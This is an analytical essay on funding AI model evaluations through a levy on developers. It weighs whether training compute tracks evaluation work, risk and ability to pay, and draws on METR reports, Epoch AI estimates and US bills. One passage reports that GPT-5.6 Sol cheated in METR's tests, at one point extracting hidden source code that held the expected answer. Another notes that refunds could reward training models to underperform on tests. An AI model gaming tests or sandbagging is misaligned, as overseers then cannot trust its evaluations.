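The number of releases affects evaluators' workload most directly, because they have to get access, run the evaluations and review the results for each one. They can't always keep up. The May 2026 version of METR's page had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR says it can't promise to cover every notable release.

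Evaluation also takes more work when it covers more risk areas. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered two dangers, that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that a model could survive and spread on its own. It left out biological and nuclear weapons, persuasion and misuse, and did not assess whether the model's goals were safe. If five areas each took five people two weeks, evaluating one model would cost about $350,000 in staff time. Thirty evaluations a year would cost $10.5 million, roughly in the same range as the Institute for Progress's figure of $13.7 million.

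*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Both can be true because better scores take far more computation. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much of it, the best score costs 10 times more.

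If the $5.7 million computing budget tripled every year, it would reach $51 million in two years, more than the salaries for developing and running evaluations combined. At 18-fold annual growth, it would pass the whole $84 million within a year. But the trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although some models cost thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* reports costs of several hundred dollars for frontier models in 2026, which also suggests that costs have not risen sharply on every test.

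Gundlach and colleagues didn't include newer benchmarks with long tasks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive. Redwood Research attributes the rise in cost per task to models completing longer tasks, and finds that the cost relative to human labour hasn't increased. Longer tasks can't explain higher costs on a fixed benchmark, where the questions stay the same length, but the finding suggests that the cost of new tests will grow roughly in line with task length. Few people have measured these costs. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data because he had found that hardly anyone, including him, knew what an hour of an AI agent's software work cost.

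A legislature could keep the cost of running models out of the levy by requiring developers to give evaluators free access. Each company would then pay to run its own models, and nobody would need to calculate its share of the total running cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI already give METR access and tokens.

Access conditions and a model's behaviour can add more work to an evaluation than the model's size does. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without its usual safeguards and access to its unedited reasoning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review the report before publication. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

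METR estimated the time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates reliable. METR thinks cheating also depends on the wording of the tasks and the instructions in the scaffold, so part of the extra work came from the evaluators' own tests. A count of training operations would not reflect this extra work.

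### The argument that compute does track the work

Training compute is still plausibly connected to evaluation workload. Models trained with more operations perform better on average, and better models need harder tests. A model that can't finish a ten-minute task doesn't need to be tested on 16-hour ones. In the earlier example, moving from 2-hour to 16-hour tasks raised both the human comparison and the running cost eightfold.

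More capable models may also need testing in more areas. The Federation of American Scientists notes that evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, and this triggered extra safeguards. Claude Opus 4 probably took more operations to train than Anthropic's earlier models. To measure how much such a model helps, evaluators may have to compare novices who use it with novices who don't, and the tests may involve secret data that needs a secure site.

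Larger models also cost more to run, but that cost rises more slowly than a levy proportional to training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite research finding that a model's parameter count is roughly proportional to the computation needed for each answer, and to the square root of training compute. In the five-developer example, A trained with 33 times as many operations as E, so its levy is 33 times as large. If each developer used all its operations to train a single model and this relationship held, A's model would cost only about six times as much to run per token.

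The rule also covers only the cost per token, and models differ in how many tokens they write. In *Video2World*, Kimi K3 took the most time, an average of 82 minutes per task, without scoring higher for it. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per task. *Proof of Time* found that raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its token use more than proportionally. Evaluators set that limit, so the cost depends on how thorough they want to be.

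When two models differ greatly in training compute, the difference is probably a good guide to which one needs more evaluation. Hardly any evaluator would spend two weeks on a model trained with 10^23 operations, while several would want to test one trained with 10^26. That supports using a compute threshold to decide which developers pay, but it is weaker support for charging a developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations twice as much as one that used 10^26.

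### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the newer and better model probably took fewer operations to train.

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more computation for pre-training than for the training that followed. Developers then found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made the later stage much more effective. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could reduce the computation needed for pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further could be matched by one that uses the new methods and costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to train further. These are round, illustrative numbers, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 may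 have cost much more.

At 9.6 per cent of training cost, the rate in the five-developer example, the levy would be about $19.4 million on the first approach and $2.1 million on the second. METR evaluated both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Its assessment of GPT-5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research, survive independently or carry out sabotage inside its developer. These topics give no reason to think that evaluating GPT-5 took a ninth of the work.

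Counting the compute used for experiments would not clearly fix this. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If so, a levy that included experiments would have been higher for GPT-5. But the spending figures cover the whole company, and evaluators don't test abandoned experiments.

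Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary, because reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of total training compute. OpenAI would then have to use more compute overall to keep improving its models. If so, compute and capability may rise together again. A levy would still have undercharged for one of the most important releases of 2025, and another advance in training methods could cause the same problem.

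The comparison is uncertain because estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute disagree. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations, although the extremes are unlikely because they combine the lowest or highest values for both chips and days. The larger figures strengthen the case that GPT-5 took fewer operations to train than GPT-4.5. They also mean that, in the earlier example of a mid-2025 levy with a threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have owed between $14 million and $40 million instead of nothing.

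### Several releases from one base

DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model by further training DeepSeek-V3, which had taken 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. If the later training was 20 per cent of R1's total, it added about 8 × 10^23. Under the ledger, which charges each operation once, R1 would then cost its developer a quarter as much as V3, although METR published separate reports on the two models, three weeks apart. Both models are below the EU threshold, so a European levy on models above it would have charged nothing for either.

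OpenAI's releases probably followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely built its reasoning models o1 and o3 on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o, but doesn't know whether they all share one base. Between August 2024 and April 2025, METR published five reports, covering GPT-4o, an early version of o1, the final o1, GPT-4.5, and o3 together with the smaller o4-mini. Under the ledger, OpenAI would have paid in full for perhaps two large pre-training runs.

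An evaluator can reuse some work when a new release is built on a familiar base model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on its conclusions about GPT-5 and mainly asked whether the new model departed from the trend. It still had to rerun the tests, which took two weeks. Charging in full for each release would therefore overstate the work, but charging only for the added training operations would often understate it.

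### What the public data show

The table combines estimates of training compute with the dates of METR's evaluation reports. The dates come from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and the estimates come from Epoch AI, except those for the two DeepSeek models. Epoch AI calls an estimate "speculative" when it has little evidence for it.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Quality of the estimate | METR evaluation reports |
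|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from published inputs | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 × 10^24, including V3 | Partly assumed | March 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | April 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision | October 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low precision | August 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision, probably too low | February 2025 |
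| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | None |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | None |
| GPT-5 | No figure, probably below GPT-4.5 | | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No figure | | November 2025, two weeks of work |

The two models with the largest compute estimates have no METR report, and the two with the smallest have one each. The mid-2025 levy would have charged xAI a large share of the budget for Grok-3 alone. Grok-3 may still have needed testing. METR has limited staff and chooses models partly by which developers cooperate and partly out of curiosity. Other evaluators may have spent months on models that METR left out. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that Britain's AI Security Institute found.

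A report is also a poor measure of effort, because one may take a week and another a month. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the only model in the table whose evaluation has a known duration, and it has no compute estimate. The data can therefore contradict the claim that evaluators' attention closely follows compute, but they can't show how many hours each model needed.

Even with better data on evaluation effort, some of the compute figures would be circular evidence. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 from their benchmark scores, so comparing those estimates with the models' abilities would find a relationship that Epoch AI had already assumed. Only developers' own compute counts, filed with a levy authority, could avoid this.

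### The records that would settle the question

For each evaluation, the authority would need the staff hours spent on access, preparing the scaffold, running tests, reading transcripts and writing up, broken down by risk area. It would also need the tokens used and their price, the hours of human comparison work, the type of access, and any tests that staff built for that model. The developer's return would supply the number of training operations, in total and since its last charged release. Calendar time would not be enough, because an evaluator may spend one week of a two-week evaluation waiting for a developer to fix a bug.

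The authority could then plot the logarithm of hours against the logarithm of operations. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the operations doubles the hours, which would justify a proportional charge for model-specific costs. A slope of 0.5 would match the square-root rule, and a slope of 0 would mean that every release takes about the same number of hours.

Telling these apart wouldn't take many evaluations. Suppose hours typically vary by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to compute, and most models in the sample are within a factor of two or three of the average size. With 20 evaluations, the slope would have a margin of error of about 0.35 either way, enough to distinguish 1 from 0.5 or 0.5 from 0. With eight, the margin would be about 0.65, which is too wide.

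METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so it has no invoices that could substitute for records of the hours worked. The US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. A levy authority could collect the hours itself by requiring evaluators to report them in order to be paid. Until it had data from about 20 evaluations, it could treat the model-specific share of the budget as an estimate and divide it equally among releases, with minor updates given less weight.

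Once the authority had the records, it could bill developers directly for the hours spent evaluating their models. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max case, OpenAI would then have paid for the tests that METR repeated because of the bug, whereas under a compute charge all payers would share that cost. Direct billing would give developers a reason to provide working access on time, but also a reason to press for shorter evaluations. The evaluator should therefore decide how many hours to spend, and the developer should have no power to refuse them.

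## Whether training compute tracks risk or ability to pay

A legislature can't use records of evaluators' hours to decide who should pay for the fixed part of the budget. It could divide that part by risk, charging developers of the most dangerous models the most, or by ability to pay, charging the richest developers the most. Training compute would be a fair basis for the charge only if it tracked risk or ability to pay.

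### The case that compute tracks risk

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* by Heim and Koessler (2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argue that models trained with more operations predict text better, that better prediction usually makes models more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. More capable models also attract more users, so a failure affects more people.

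Scaling laws describe how a model's predictions improve with training compute. Researchers find them by training models of many sizes and plotting their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss falls roughly as a power of training compute, L = a × C^(−b), where C is the number of operations and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in operations would cut the remaining loss by about 11 per cent. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reproduced a plot of 231 language models in which larger runs clearly reached lower loss.

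A levy proportional to compute fits scaling laws poorly, because they describe what happens when compute is multiplied. With the same exponent, a developer that doubled its training operations would double its charge for a 3 per cent reduction in loss. The logarithmic formula, which adds the same weight for every tenfold increase in compute, fits the laws better, but nobody has shown that harm rises with the logarithm of compute either.

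Heim and Koessler accept that the other links are weaker, and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on a few of these, even larger models did better again. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

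Heim and Koessler still recommend using training compute because the better measures are harder to use. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. A developer might also lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but using less compute usually does weaken it. They therefore want to use compute as a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and evaluations would then determine which safeguards they need.

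Their general rule is that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. By that rule, compute is a worse basis for a levy than for a duty to notify. Notifying is a small burden, and if the model turns out to be harmless, later evaluation can correct the mistake. A $48 million bill is a large burden, and the evaluators' findings would not change it. But an overcharged developer can still release its model, so the mistake is less serious than imposing the wrong safeguards.

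### What the critics add

According to Heim and Koessler, Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They cite her for the point that the proxy is crude, but object that she lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misrepresents the laws that use them. Their reply supports using compute as a threshold, because a crude measure is good enough to start an inquiry, but not as the basis for a levy, where it would determine how much each developer owes.

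In the same year, Gupta and colleagues argued that regulators were neglecting data. One of their examples is image segmentation, in which a model divides a picture into labelled regions. It is useful for assessing damaged buildings and for choosing military targets. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. This is limited evidence against a levy, because UniLSeg specialises in segmentation, while PaliGemma is a general model and the compute thresholds are meant for general-purpose models.

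Their broader, more serious argument is that harm comes from the combination of a model, the data it has seen and the purpose someone uses it for. They count documents that a user supplies with a question as data. A small model trained on well-chosen laboratory protocols could therefore worry an evaluator more than a large one trained on the open web. Sammet and Wale's data tax wouldn't solve this, because it counts bytes regardless of what they contain. Charging for dangerous data would require someone to judge each dataset.

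The JRC study, which Heim co-wrote a year after his defence of thresholds, concedes that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Erben and colleagues give several reasons. Some models now improve their answers by using more computation when they respond. Others learn from text that another model wrote or from their own attempts at tasks. Frequent updates also make it hard to tell a new model from an old one.

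The shift towards later training was quick. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much. They expected that if compute stopped tracking risk, it would do so gradually. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that they probably wouldn't have predicted DeepSeek's shift towards later training if they had done their analysis a year earlier.

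They still call compute the best proxy available before release, and their evidence supports a loose connection. Over a decade, training compute rose by eight orders of magnitude while language models gained many new abilities. As with evaluation workload, this is a better reason to use compute to decide who pays than to decide how much each developer pays.

### Getting more from fewer operations

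Algorithmic efficiency means reaching the same result with fewer operations, through better data, model designs or training methods. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues cite work in which extra training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. Models this small are still less flexible across subjects, and a 2025 study suggests that reasoning improves more broadly only from about 1.6 billion parameters.

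Other measurements also show large gains for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls each year, but this is weaker evidence about training because it is based on the prices users pay, which also fall as chips get cheaper.

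Gupta and colleagues report a similar trend for image classifiers. In less than a year, accuracy rose from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent while the operations required fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those totals are far too small for a training run, so they must be the operations needed to process one image. They show that models needed less compute to run, but not whether they needed less to train.

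The main danger with a threshold is that efficient models fall below it. The effect on a levy depends on who becomes more efficient. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds in a year. If all five developers in the running example cut their runs by that much and stay above the threshold, their shares of the $84 million budget don't change. If only developer B does, it can build an equally able model with 6.7 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26. Its bill falls from $19.2 million to $7.6 million, and the other four each pay 18 per cent more.

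Developers may use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut compute, as Erben and colleagues report the industry has tended to do. B might then train with 2 × 10^26 operations again and pay the same fee for a much more capable model.

A levy could adjust for this by charging for "effective compute", the number of training operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than a plain count of operations but is much harder to measure. To measure the gain from one technique, researchers would have to train models with and without it. Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive and suggest that the authorities fund a few targeted ones. Even then, a levy would need a separate adjustment for each developer, since each keeps its methods secret.

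### What changes when the number sets a price

Some complaints about thresholds matter less for a levy. Gupta and colleagues object that the 10^26 threshold has no technical basis, and a threshold treats models just above and just below it very differently. A levy charged only on operations above an exempt minimum would treat those models almost alike. Having a measure before training is also less important for a levy, because the authority can send a provisional bill and correct it later.

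Small but dangerous models are a bigger problem. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. At the five-developer example's rate of $9.6 million per 10^26 operations, the developer of a model trained with 10^23 operations would owe $9,600. To charge that developer the $1.4 million that developer E owes, the legislature would need a rate for biology about 150 times as high. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit these tools at all, because the tools' abilities depend much more on the quality of the data.

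A developer can also raise the risk without further training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a new report when a developer makes a "substantial modification" to how it deploys a model, such as releasing the weights, letting users fine-tune the model or adding a feature. Each of these could change what people can do with the model, but none would increase a charge based on training compute.

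The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also covered distilled models, which learn from larger ones, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A levy based only on the compute used to train each model would leave much the same gap.

A charge for creating risk should also fall when the payer reduces the risk. Under the closed list, a developer that spent another 10^25 operations on making its model refuse dangerous requests would owe up to $960,000 more, while one that removed its safeguards after training would owe nothing extra. A threshold has this effect only on developers whose models are close to it, but a charge has it on every payer.

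Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds may discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but could prove valuable later. A levy would spread this disincentive across all training runs, but the effect would be weak if the levy fell as a share of training costs as quickly as the earlier projection suggests.

Pricing the risk would require estimating the probability and size of the harm. The House bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer's models had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected annual loss would be $1 million. At one in a hundred, it would be $10 million. No one can reliably tell these cases apart, and the bill doesn't require anyone to price them.

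The legislature could instead bill by compute and refund part of the charge if evaluators found no dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler recommend something similar for precautionary safeguards, which developers could drop once tests showed they were unnecessary. But a refund would reward a developer for training its model to do badly on the tests. The House bill's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result wouldn't prevent this, because the refund would go to the developer.

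### From training cost to the money to pay

Training compute tracks the cost of a training run quite well, which Heim and Koessler count as an advantage because it means a compute threshold spares small firms. At $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million and DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 about $5.3 million. Both come to roughly $160 million per 10^26 operations, mainly because the two companies used similar chips at similar utilisation. Compute tracks cost less closely when developers use different hardware, and a developer that gets half the utilisation from the same chips pays twice as much per operation.

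The link between training compute and ability to pay also weakens as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028.

A developer's total spending is much larger than the cost of its final training runs. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5's training compute implies a cost of $120 million to $560 million. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2024 was about $5 billion, so the run cost between 2 and 11 per cent of that. Two developers with the same chargeable operations could therefore have very different research budgets.

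Compute is a much worse guide to wealth. In the earlier example of an $84 million levy in mid-2025, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, xAI, then about two years old, would have paid $63 million. Google and Meta, two of the world's richest companies, would have paid nothing, because on Epoch AI's estimates neither had a model above the threshold. A European levy in July 2024 might have had a similar result. Heim and Koessler found that Inflection-2, from the small company Inflection, was then the only model available in the EU officially reported as above 10^25 operations, though estimates also put models from Google and OpenAI above that level.

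The table shows invented finances for the five hypothetical developers. A is a start-up that trains heavily and is funded by investors. B sells access to its models. C is a technology group that earns its money from advertising and publishes its models' weights for anyone to use. D is a smaller company with paying customers, and E is a small open-weight developer. The bills come from the proportional formula with a threshold of 10^25.

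| Developer | Training cost | Development spending over three years | Revenue last year | Bill | Share of three-year spending | Share of last year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 million | $8 billion | $400 million | $48.0 million | 0.6% | 12% |
| B | $200 million | $25 billion | $20 billion | $19.2 million | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| C | $120 million | $40 billion | $150 billion | $11.5 million | 0.03% | 0.008% |
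| D | $40 million | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $3.8 million | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| E | $15 million | $400 million | $30 million | $1.4 million | 0.4% | 5% |

A pays about 20 times as large a share of its spending as C does, but about 1,500 times as large a share of its revenue. Even so, a company that can find $500 million for one training run can probably find another $48 million, at least while its investors are willing. Revenue understates how much a start-up with rich backers can pay, and it also overstates how much of C's money is related to AI.

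E is harder to judge. It has spent $400 million in three years, but it gives its models away, and other companies may earn more from running them than it does. A levy on E's revenue would be tiny even if millions of people used its models. A levy on its compute would at least charge it for building them, but E has few customers to pass the cost on to.

A ceiling on the charge would protect firms with little income, much as the Digital Services Act caps its fee as a share of a company's worldwide net income. If no developer had to pay more than 1 per cent of its revenue, A would owe $4 million and E $300,000. The others would have to cover the remaining $79.7 million. If they split it in proportion to their training compute, B would owe $44.3 million, C $26.6 million and D $8.9 million. B's bill would more than double, although C has over seven times B's revenue. To avoid that, the legislature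 would have to divide the shortfall in proportion to revenue too.

### Combined designs in existing laws and bills

Legislators have already added measures of company size to the compute threshold. New York's original spending test measured nearly the same thing as the threshold, because 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. New York replaced it with a $500 million revenue test like California's, which adds information about company size that an operation count can't supply.

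The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by both revenue and spending. Under the July House bill, a frontier developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Developer A would have fallen below that threshold but would be large under the July bill.

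*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The changes it lists concern state laws, incident reports and audits, and don't include the size tests.

These tests determine which developers have the heavier duties, so a levy could use them to decide who pays and still divide the cost by any base. The next table divides an $84 million budget this way. It assumes three-year revenue of $600 million for A, $30 billion for B and $400 billion for C, so all three meet the House bill's test for a large developer.

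| Who pays | Divided by | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | Operations | $48.0 million | $19.2 million | $11.5 million | $3.8 million | $1.4 million |
| California and New York test | Operations | $0 | $52.5 million | $31.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| California and New York test | Last year's revenue | $0 | $9.9 million | $74.1 million | $0 | $0 |
| House bill, large developers | Operations | $51.2 million | $20.5 million | $12.3 million | $0 | $0 |
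| House bill, large developers | Three-year spending | $9.2 million | $28.8 million | $46.0 million | $0 | $0 |

#### A revenue test

The California and New York revenue test exempts A, the developer that does the most training. If A's revenue then rose from $400 million to $501 million, a levy divided by operations would charge it $51.2 million, about a tenth of its revenue, after charging it nothing the year before. A levy divided by revenue would charge it only about $250,000. The threshold and the levy therefore need to use the same measure, because combining a revenue threshold with a compute-based levy produces the worst result for a growing start-up.

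Revenue is the simplest measure to add, because companies already prepare audited accounts. If the authority also divided the bill in proportion to revenue, it would need to know only whether a developer had passed 10^26 operations, and most of the work of estimating and checking compute would disappear. But this would be unfair to C, which would pay 88 per cent of the budget largely because of its advertising business. Counting only AI revenue would reduce C's bill, but then someone would have to decide how much of the revenue from an advertisement to attribute to the model that chose it.

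#### Revenue and spending together

The House bill's spending test covers a developer like A that a $500 million revenue threshold would miss. Dividing the budget by spending also charges A an amount it could more easily afford. But a firm must pass the revenue test as well as the spending test. If A had kept its models for its own research and earned only $40 million in three years, it wouldn't be a large developer however much it spent, and B and C would pay the whole budget. This gap is odd because the bill requires very large developers' assessments to cover the risks of models they use internally, yet a lab that only uses its models internally might never earn enough to need an assessment.

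A spending test is also harder to apply. The bill counts money paid or incurred for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company records it. Company accounts don't normally show that total. If a data centre trains models at night and serves customers during the day, the company would have to divide its cost between the two. Buying the data centre outright could also put several years' costs into one period, while a competitor renting the same chips would spread them out. Because the definition includes security and evaluation, a levy based on it would charge a developer more for testing its own models.

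The bill applies its size tests on the first day of every month. That works for duties, but a levy would need a single date each year. Otherwise, the list of payers could change every month while the authority was dividing one annual budget. A levy that also used compute as its base would need three separate figures from each developer, and the number of operations would be the hardest to check.

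#### Designation

When the European Commission designates a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk, it considers criteria that include the model's number of parameters, the quality and size of its training data, and its number of users. Heim and Koessler point out that the number of users complements compute because it identifies the most widely used models. The number of users is known only after release, but that is soon enough to calculate a levy's final bill.

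Designation would better identify which developers should pay, but not how much each should pay. Suppose the Commission designated a sixth developer's model, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, because its unusual capability made it risky. Under the proportional formula, that developer would owe about $760,000, the smallest bill of the six. The legislature could set a minimum charge for designated models, but it would have to base the amount on something other than the operation count.

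If A persuaded the Commission that its models posed no systemic risk and was therefore exempted from the levy, the other four developers' bills would rise by 133 per cent, just as they would if A did no chargeable training that year. They would have a reason to oppose A's argument even if it was right. Each decision would also take officials time and could end in court, so the authority couldn't be sure who had to pay until the disputes were over. Collecting the levy until the Commission ruled would maintain revenue, but without refunds some developers would have paid for a risk that their models turned out not to pose.
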